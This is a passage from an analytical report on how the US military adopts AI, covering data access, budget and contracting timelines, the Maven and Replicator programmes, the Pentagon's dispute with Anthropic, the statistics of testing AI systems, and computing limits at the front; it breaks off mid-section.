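Pentagon leaders have tried to solve the problem by issuing orders. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave its branches 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data at every level of classification. A May 2021 memo had already required these catalogues, but the 2026 order is stronger. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's AI office can direct the release of data to any cleared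 user with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. Shaffer was speaking after the 2026 order, so it had not made access easy.

Some of this caution is justified, because a model connected to everything could reveal a great deal to a spy or a careless user. US Strategic Command is setting up a registry of AI models and working out how to track who has access to them. Ukraine has a partial workaround. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes a secure platform where developers send their code and models are trained, so the developers never handle the footage. This probably makes it harder for them to see why a model fails, but it helps them much more than being refused the data would.

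Data also goes out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that existing data may become irrelevant when the mission or surroundings change, and that it takes human judgment to notice. Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that Ukraine adds more than five terabytes of footage a day to the collection it opened to allies in March 2026. A military that needs months to get recordings to its developers would be training models on an earlier stage of the war.

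### What general models change

Goldfarb and Lindsay developed their theory before chatbots reached the public, when most military AI needed a large set of labelled examples for each task. General models learn from web text, books and code, and can often do a new job with few examples or none. *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026) describes a Navy pilot project in which a general model helps sailors maintain a ship's radar by looking up relevant passages in documents. The model needs the manuals but not thousands of labelled repairs. In the account that Steckler cites, computer vision had brought Maven to 1,000 targets a day, and adding Claude, Anthropic's general model, raised that to 5,000.

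General models can also do much of the data work themselves. They can write code to convert between formats, suggest labels for people to check, and flag errors such as an odometer that runs backwards. This makes Anderson's complaint about scattered, unlabelled data less serious than it was in 2024, especially for documents and for joining existing records. General models help less with data for machines that have to sense and move. The Navy task force behind the radar assistant is also using crewed warships to collect training data for crewless ones.

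Better models may also use prediction to take over some decisions that now seem to require judgment. For example, a model with access to enough past orders could predict what a commander would choose. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that ride-hailing firms could automate routes and billing but still needed a human driver in crowded streets. Waymo's cars now drive themselves in such streets, with remote workers to help in difficult situations.

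Secrecy remains a problem however capable the model is. A general model is unlikely to have learned the classified radar signature of a Chinese destroyer from public text, and giving it that signature requires permission.

A model also cannot restore data that nobody collected or sensor data that a ship has overwritten. It can flag a bulldozer's recorded mileage as wrong, but that does not establish how far the bulldozer went. If it fills in missing repair times from the manual, those jobs will appear to have taken the standard time, and the records will not show which engines are wearing out early.

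The hardest data to get is from wars that have not happened. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s over this sort of problem. According to Lindsay, Parnas argued that designers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Simulations can supply millions of imaginary battles, but they contain their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. Human planners and rival militaries have the same gap in their knowledge, so it does not give either side an obvious advantage. But the gap makes it hard to know before a war how far to trust a model's advice about that war.

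### Signs of failure

A project that is failing at this step can still give an impressive demonstration, because engineers can clean a small sample of data by hand. Evaluators can learn more by asking which live source the model will use, who controls that source and whether they have agreed to share it. A project is in trouble if its team cannot answer these questions after several months, if its users still spend most of the day gathering information after the software has arrived, or if its leaders have to repeat an old order to release the same data.

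Repair data may be unreliable if half of all repairs are recorded as taking six or twelve minutes, or if the reporting rate is rising but nobody has checked the reports against actual vehicles. For target recognition, the number of correctly labelled examples of rare but important things, such as a missile launch or a hidden vehicle, is a better measure than the number of terabytes stored, which is of little use. Another good measure is the number of days between a sensor recording something new and an updated model reaching the unit. If that number is not falling, the model is probably falling behind changes in the war, even while the store of data grows.

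## Getting money, requirements and contracts

A team with a suitable task and usable data still needs someone to pay for its tool. A new programme in the US military usually waits about two years for its money, because the services plan their spending long before Congress approves it. Teams can start much sooner if they use money they already have, but many tools that begin this way never spread beyond a trial.

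### One tool, from 2026 to 2029

Suppose in December 2026 some officers at an Army headquarters want an AI tool that drafts resupply plans. The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027. The Pentagon has almost finished its budget for that year, so the officers have to aim for fiscal 2029. The Army settles its plan for 2029 in the summer of 2027, the Pentagon's leaders review it in the autumn, and the president sends it to Congress in early 2028. If Congress approves it on time, the money arrives on 1 October 2028, 22 months after the officers had the idea.

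Meanwhile, the officers write a requirement. It might call for a tool that runs on a secret network and drafts a plan for 15,000 soldiers within an hour. A clear requirement helps the Army defend its request and helps companies work out what to build. But it can also go out of date. Officers writing in 2027 can only describe the AI they know, and a company may still be working to that description in 2029.

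They also have to ask for the right type of money. Research money pays for development and stays available for two years, procurement money buys finished equipment and generally lasts three, and operations money covers running costs and lasts one. An AI tool is hard to fit into these categories because its supplier may be developing, selling and running it all at once. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let some software programmes pay for everything from a single account. Other programmes have to guess well in advance how much of each type they will need.

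Congress watches these accounts closely. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that when he asked a House subcommittee for money to set it up, the members wanted a line-by-line account of his request, but he needed room to experiment. They had good reason to ask, because control of spending is Congress's main power over the Pentagon. Congress can also make the Pentagon keep spending on old equipment. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and pay for one that copes better with jamming, but legislators dislike its replacement plans and have repeatedly refused.

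Congress often misses the 1 October deadline. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government at about the previous year's level. These laws normally forbid new starts, meaning programmes not funded the year before, so the resupply tool would have to wait. Failing to pass even a stopgap is worse, because the government then shuts down. Steckler notes that the 2025 shutdown, the longest in American history, delayed funding for various defence contracts.

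The last step is the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the main choices. A fixed-price contract suits a tool that officials can describe precisely. If the work is too uncertain to price, the government can agree to reimburse the company's costs. Agencies have also used "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules, to develop more advanced AI. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from such purchases. The Army's negotiators might therefore have to work out terms on data rights and testing that another office had already settled.

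The table assumes that Congress is five months late and that the Army signs a contract two months later. It counts one model generation about every five months, which was Anthropic's pace after it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Versions 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 followed by the end of September 2025.

| Date | Step | New model generations so far |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Officers propose the tool | 0 |
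| July 2027 | The Army includes it in its plan for fiscal 2029 | About 1 |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress | About 3 |
| October 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins under a continuing resolution | About 4 |
| March 2029 | Congress passes a full budget | About 5 |
| May 2029 | The Army signs a contract | About 6 |

The six missed generations may matter less than it seems, because version numbers are a crude measure of progress. Some agencies also buy AI as a continuing service, and if the Army does the same, its supplier can put the latest model into the tool in 2029. The Army still loses 29 months of use, and the tool may be designed around the weaknesses of 2027's models even though it runs a better one.

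### From a pilot to a permanent programme

Most officers in this position would try not to wait. They might find research money, sign an other transaction agreement and have a prototype within months. But to equip the whole Army, they would probably need a programme of record (a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget), which would put them back in the two-year cycle.

Even a successful prototype can face a funding gap. A trial that starts in January 2027 and succeeds by January 2028 is too late for the fiscal 2029 plan, which the Army will have settled in summer 2027. The next chance is fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029, so the team has to find other money for 21 months. It can avoid the gap only by asking for production money before it knows whether the tool works. A pilot is in danger if nobody can name the budget line that will pay for it after the trial, or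 if its sponsors keep extending the trial without any service adding the tool to its plans.

Radha Plumb, who used to run the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz think the Pentagon has too many pilots of this kind, and they count its new contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic among them (*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, 2025). Their example of success is CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it around the world six months later, which they attribute partly to operators working directly with developers.

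Plumb's old office led that effort, so she has an interest in how people judge it. CSIS cites an April 2025 audit that found the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding CJADC2 and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. Both accounts could be right, since a useful first version can spread quickly while the larger network remains poorly defined.

Maven began as an experiment in the Pentagon's intelligence office in 2017, and it took nine years for the Pentagon to order that it become a programme of record. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. In 2022, the Biden administration split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled the computer vision, and the Pentagon's AI office, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract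 passed $1 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record and gave the AI office 30 days to take over oversight. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the system and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network.

Maven grew a great deal before it had this status. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS put the number at roughly 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. American forces were also using it in the war with Iran before Feinberg signed his memo. A tool with strong backers can evidently spread without a permanent programme. Programme status should make Maven's funding more predictable and clarify who is in charge, although the second benefit has been slow to appear. Vincent reported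 in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in late November who was directing the system.

### Replicator and LUCAS

In August 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a plan to give troops several thousand cheap autonomous drones and other craft within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small exploding drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

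Replicator used money the services already had instead of waiting for a new budget line. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented this as a way to move faster without new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had the opposite effect, because the services insisted on using their existing contracting arrangements. A committee drawn from the services chose the drones, and some of the officers making those decisions may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

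People who worked on a disappointing programme may prefer to blame procedure, but Steckler also found industrial causes. American factories could not mass-produce drones, and rules against Chinese components in weapons made American drones far more expensive than Ukrainian ones. A better contract would not have fixed either problem quickly.

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) went much faster. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drones were flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The money came through a programme set up in 2022 to buy new technologies faster. Steckler concludes that the Pentagon should hire more small, specialised firms.

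LUCAS is good evidence that the American system can buy a weapon quickly, but it was an easier task than Replicator. SpektreWorks copied the Iranian Shahed, a drone that armies had already used in large numbers, so it already knew the basic design worked. LUCAS was also a single product from a single firm, whereas Replicator had to satisfy several services. A $30 million order is also small by Pentagon standards, and at the Switchblade's price it would pay for only about 300 drones.

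### What the reforms change

American officials have tried to fix military purchasing for decades. Steckler cites an Army study of attempts between 1960 and 2009, which found that reviewers kept reaching similar conclusions and achieving only minor improvements. In August 2025, the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its notoriously slow formal process for approving requirements. It has since replaced its Program Executive Offices with Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who each control a group of related purchases. Under this system, one executive could have managed both halves of the Switchblade.

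Steckler thinks both changes carry risks. JCIDS was slow, but it helped define what the military needed, and without minimum standards companies may be less sure what to build. The new executives also take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, and they do so after the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025. Central control doesn't guarantee speed either. The F-35 fighter programme has had a single joint office since 2001 but has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

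Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which demanded data catalogues, also created a Barrier Removal Board. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain that the board can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. They think the Pentagon was right to clear away many of these rules but now needs the staff and infrastructure to use AI widely.

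These reforms would not bring the imagined resupply tool much closer. The officers can write their requirement while they wait for the budget, so approving it faster would not make the money arrive before October 2028. The board cannot waive the ban on new starts, which is law. If the board eliminated the two months between the budget and the contract, the Army would sign the contract in March 2029 instead of May, 27 months after the idea instead of 29. Congress put parts of two purchasing reform bills into its defence policy act for fiscal 2026, but it kept the annual budget.

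The reforms help more when a tool is already funded. Hegseth's strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves very little time for testing. If the Pentagon can meet this deadline, a working tool need not fall more than one generation behind. The rule helps companies new to classified work less. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

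Staff with a recent model may also be unable to do much with it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says they do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, and a Pentagon task force was already teaching sailors to build agents in July. But the account illustrates how a military could meet the 30-day target and get much less from a model than a private customer does.

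President Trump backed the same approach on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). He ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again required deployment of new models within about a month. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum puts no office in charge of that work and directs no money to it.

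Hegseth's department set July as the deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The demonstrations were the first public test of the January strategy and were supposed to provide evidence that the new approach worked. Kane and Chaudhry reported in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. A late demonstration doesn't mean that a project has failed.

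The administration has also requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, the largest request ever and about 50% more than Congress provided for 2026. The final amount still depended on Congress when Steckler wrote in August. He worries that extra money could push the Pentagon into buying immature technology or more of its usual expensive systems. The $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network is only about 0.15% of the request, so Congress could cut the total heavily without touching it. A long continuing resolution might harm the two programmes more than a cut to the total, since it would normally hold their funding to about the previous year's level.

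In August 2025, Pentagon leaders moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs much of this work, into the research and engineering department. Plumb and Horowitz saw this as a demotion that would make AI look like a research project. The office has since gained oversight of the Maven Smart System, which suggests that the move did not sideline it. On 13 November 2026, it became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In September, Trump had told federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the office has superhuman AI. The office says that its existing programmes and partnerships will continue, but Vincent found that its website now lists only its two most senior officials.

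### Depending on one supplier

Until May 2026, Anthropic was the only company with a frontier model authorised for the Pentagon's most secret networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they began discussing wider use of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

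Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth thought a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also objected on security grounds, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). He said there were doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software, because it could change Claude's guardrails and internal settings and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude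 in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

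Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had also considered using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude, which would have treated it as essential to national security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, not the open enforcement of contract terms.

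On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

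Whoever wins, the dispute gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a model that people already rely on. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for withdrawing Claude passed on 2 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including all of Maven's some months earlier. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the withdrawal was finished more than a month after the deadline. The change therefore took about seven months, far longer than the 30 days allowed for adopting a new model but much less than the two years needed to get money for a new programme.

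Michael said relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending a change he had helped bring about, so this is weak evidence about which model is best, but his argument for having several suppliers doesn't depend on that comparison. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight.

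Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon less if they all object to the same contract term. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being treated as a security threat. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials made a similar argument in October, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. So far, the threat has not kept the largest AI companies away, since OpenAI and Google signed agreements after the dispute became public. But Steckler reports that employees at both companies resigned over their Pentagon contracts, and Maven had already lost its first major partner in 2018 because of employee protests.

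## Testing a system before it is trusted in combat

Once the Army has a contract for its resupply tool, it still has to find out through test and evaluation whether the tool's plans would keep 15,000 soldiers supplied. The time this takes varies widely. Ukraine approves some drones in two weeks, while one American helicopter drone took seven years to get from contract to clearance.

American testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, which the law requires for weapons and other combat equipment, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible. The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of major programmes. It assesses whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system (effectiveness),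 whether the system is reliable, safe and usable enough for daily service (suitability), and whether it can withstand attack, including cyberattack (survivability).

Many systems fall short in testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated only 4 of 11 systems fully effective and 3 of 13 fully suitable. Over the previous nine years, about half earned each rating. The 2025 samples are small and cover all kinds of equipment, but they suggest that a system can go through years of development and still not work well for troops.

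CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not match its performance in the field. The resupply tool could forecast fuel use very accurately and still fail if officers needed two hours to understand each plan.

### Why learning systems are harder to test than missiles

Engineers can describe most of what affects a missile with a fairly short list of variables, such as its speed, altitude and temperature and the target's movements. Physics also helps them predict how the missile will perform between tested conditions. If it works at ranges of 5 and 10 kilometres, it will probably work at 7. But a model that recognises vehicles in photographs takes in millions of pixel values, and nobody can list every combination of light, mud, camouflage and camera angle. It may handle two scenes correctly and get a similar one wrong. The Pentagon's AI office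 (CDAO) acknowledged in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that nobody can test all operating conditions.

The enemy also chooses some of the system's inputs. Steckler recalls that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Testers can include any trick they think of, but an enemy looks for the ones they missed. Missile designers have the same problem with decoys and jamming, so AI systems differ from missiles here only in degree.

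Models also change after they are approved. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. They think testing a system once and then using it indefinitely is therefore obsolete. Testers can rerun old test cases on each new version, but those cases may not reveal new faults.

Testers may also know little about how the supplier built the model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are poorly suited to military purchasing because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. For example, a government tester who cannot see the training data cannot tell whether it includes the test photographs. A model that had memorised the answers would score much higher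 on the test than it would on new photographs.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *p* would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

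$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table's last column shows the pace testers would need if they started over with a new model every 30 days, the Pentagon's deadline for adopting one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 1 |
| 1% | 299 | About 10 |
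| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 1,000 |

Developers can run a hundred realistic trials a day on software that drafts documents, but hardly on a system whose tests require aircraft, a firing range and troops. Even 20 successful live shots in a row would only show that a missile's failure rate is below about 14%. Missile engineers can also draw on physics and tests of individual parts, but these are less helpful for predicting how a learning system will behave.

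These numbers are also minimums. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim about a 1% failure rate from 299 to 473. Even a system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which troops will use the system. Suppose testers run ten trials at each of 30 sites, and the system either passes all ten trials at a site or fails all ten. The 300 results are then equivalent to only 30 independent trials, which can rule out a failure rate above about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would allow.

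Using trials to estimate how often a model will fail in battle assumes that failures are independent and that battle conditions match those of the trials. Neither assumption holds in war. If 500 drones carry the same model and meet the same new decoy on the same morning, they may all fail together. The enemy will also try to recreate the conditions in which the model fails, so its failure rate could be far higher in battle than in the trials, and more trials under the old conditions would not correct the estimate.

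Results from earlier versions and human checking can both reduce the number of trials needed. The formula treats each new model as a complete unknown, but testers can give some weight to results from a very similar earlier version, although there is no simple rule for how much. If staff catch nine out of ten bad supply plans, a tool that produces a bad plan 1% of the time will get one past them only 0.1% of the time, and testers can run 299 trials of the tool instead of 2,995. They would also have to check that staff still catch nine out of ten when they are busy.

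### What has made testing slow or fast

The US Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting. It first flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles, took longer. The contract dates from 1992 and testing began in 1995, but the first system did not enter service until 2008.

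Testing was not the only reason this took so long. Engineers were still developing both systems during the trials, and THAAD failed its tests for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. With less testing, the Army might have received THAAD sooner, but the system often wouldn't have worked.

Long testing doesn't guarantee a good result either. A series of accidents grounded the Fire Scout fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

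According to RAND figures that Steckler cites, testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. If testing also took 21% of an aircraft programme's time, eliminating it would make the programme only about 1.27 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. Testing could take a much larger share of the time for AI software. A team that produces an update in one week and tests it for four spends 80% of its time on testing, so writing the update instantly would save only one week out of five. Faster development therefore makes testing a larger share of the total time, unless AI speeds up testing too.

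Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve uncrewed systems. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. It could move this fast because it was fighting for its survival and because the drones were cheap, plentiful and mostly under human control. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

That approach is less suitable for a drone as expensive as the Switchblade, which struggled in Ukraine partly because limited early testing had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

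### Cuts to the offices that check

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office is supposed to assess weapons independently, so that Congress and troops don't have to rely on the people selling them or managing their purchase. In December 2024 it issued *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which sets out how to conduct operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

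Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Steckler puts the original cuts at nearly 74% of staff and 80% of the budget. His staff figure is higher than the drop in GAO's figures, perhaps because it includes contractors.

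The office also oversaw fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because the office merged some entries and dropped others that no longer needed much attention. For instance, it stopped overseeing a chemical-weapons detector because the design had stabilised. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

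The individual services still run most of the trials, so the cuts mainly weaken DOT&E's independent check on them. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged testing fully adequate for only 16 of 26 systems. In some of the other cases, the services had tested a version different from the one troops would receive, used unrealistic conditions or barred cyber testers from certain networks. Even excellent results from such tests can be a poor guide to how a system will perform in combat.

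Outsiders now have less chance of noticing problems. In August 2026, Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. Two senior Democrats on the armed services committees demanded an explanation.

The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee its use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the AI office's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts that month.

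Its main forum for solving problems with other parts of the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but officials doubted they would fill the vacancies during the current restructuring.

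GAO also asked ten military organisations about one use of AI each. Seven expected to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified the operational risks. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

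Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, and the organisations answered in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy. The division mostly provides guidance and tools, so its vacancies don't prove that any system went untested. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a unit that doesn't monitor a model may not notice when an update makes it worse.

### Testing before use and testing in use

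Simulation can provide thousands of trials quickly. The resupply tool could plan for 3,000 imaginary divisions overnight. But if the simulator leaves out blown bridges, the tool could pass every trial and still send lorries to a river they cannot cross. DOT&E therefore wants developers to compare simulated results with live ones, and in fiscal 2025 it rejected two planning documents that did not provide enough resources for this work. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships also had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

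Simulation is probably most useful for finding likely failures, which testers can then try to reproduce in a smaller number of live trials. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to test repeatedly during development, using digital twins (detailed computer models of a system) and continuing advice from users. CNAS recommends adapting test-safety rules for uncrewed systems, since a crash with nobody aboard puts fewer lives at risk. That would let testers try dangerous conditions sooner.

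A military can gather evidence from real work by releasing a tool in stages. It can begin in "shadow mode", in which the tool makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. If the recommendations compare well with the staff's decisions, one unit uses the tool for real and others follow, with the old method kept ready. If 50 headquarters each asked the resupply tool for two plans a day, it would produce 3,000 plans in 30 days. That is just enough to test for a failure rate below 0.1%, provided that the cases are varied and somebody checks the results.

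Shadow mode works best for frequent tasks whose mistakes come to light quickly. An air-defence system that decides which aircraft are hostile could also run this way, and the crew of a warship near busy air routes would soon learn how often it mistakes airliners for attackers. But the crew would encounter very few real attackers in peacetime, so they would learn little about how often the system misses one.

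The cost of a failure should therefore determine how much testing comes before use.

| Use of AI | Likely cost of one failure | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting supply plans that staff check | Some wasted work | Shadow mode, then gradual release |
| Helping a pilot steer a cheap drone | A lost drone | Short trial, then testing in combat |
| Deciding which aircraft to shoot down | Possibly hundreds of lives | Simulation and full live trials, repeated after major changes |

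Even a $1,000 drone could kill friendly troops if it chooses its own target, so its software needs much more testing than software that only helps a pilot steer. Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping tests can also backfire, because troops may avoid a system whose faults nobody has identified.

War strengthens the case for fielding a useful system sooner, since soldiers may die while they wait for it. Steckler notes that in a war for national survival, fielding something too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. Yet even Ukraine, which has strong reasons to hurry, has not adopted fully autonomous weapons at scale. Human pilots still outperform them, and Ukrainian forces tolerate less unreliability when a failure would mean losing more than a drone.

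## Running AI at the front with little power and bandwidth

A model that works well in a data centre can be too large to run on a drone or vehicle. Designers can run a model on the device itself, on a computer in a nearby vehicle or command post, or in a distant data centre. The further back they put it, the more power and memory it has, and the more the device depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

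| Where the model runs | Power, weight and heat | Memory | Delay | Exposure to the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Up to some tens of watts, from the battery that also turns the propellers | Usually a few gigabytes | No network delay, but slow computing | Jamming does not stop the model |
| Vehicle or command post | Hundreds of watts to a few kilowatts, from engines and generators | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes | Usually short over a clear link | An enemy can jam the link or trace its signals |
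| Distant data centre | Megawatts, with industrial cooling | Many terabytes | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | An enemy can jam any radio link on the way or attack the building |

Command posts have little electricity to spare. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, describes the headquarters of a battlegroup, a force of 600 to 1,200 troops. Ten to fifteen staff work in tents, buildings or underground, mostly on hardened laptops, and draw limited power from their vehicles, supplemented by generators. An AI adviser could run there, but commanders usually go forward once the fighting starts, and their armoured vehicles have much less room for servers and batteries. Signals from a data link back to the headquarters could also help the enemy target them.

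### Memory and speed

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the computer normally has to read all the parameters from memory. The speed at which the chip can do this, its memory bandwidth, sets a ceiling on how fast the model can write:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the parameters read for each token}}$$

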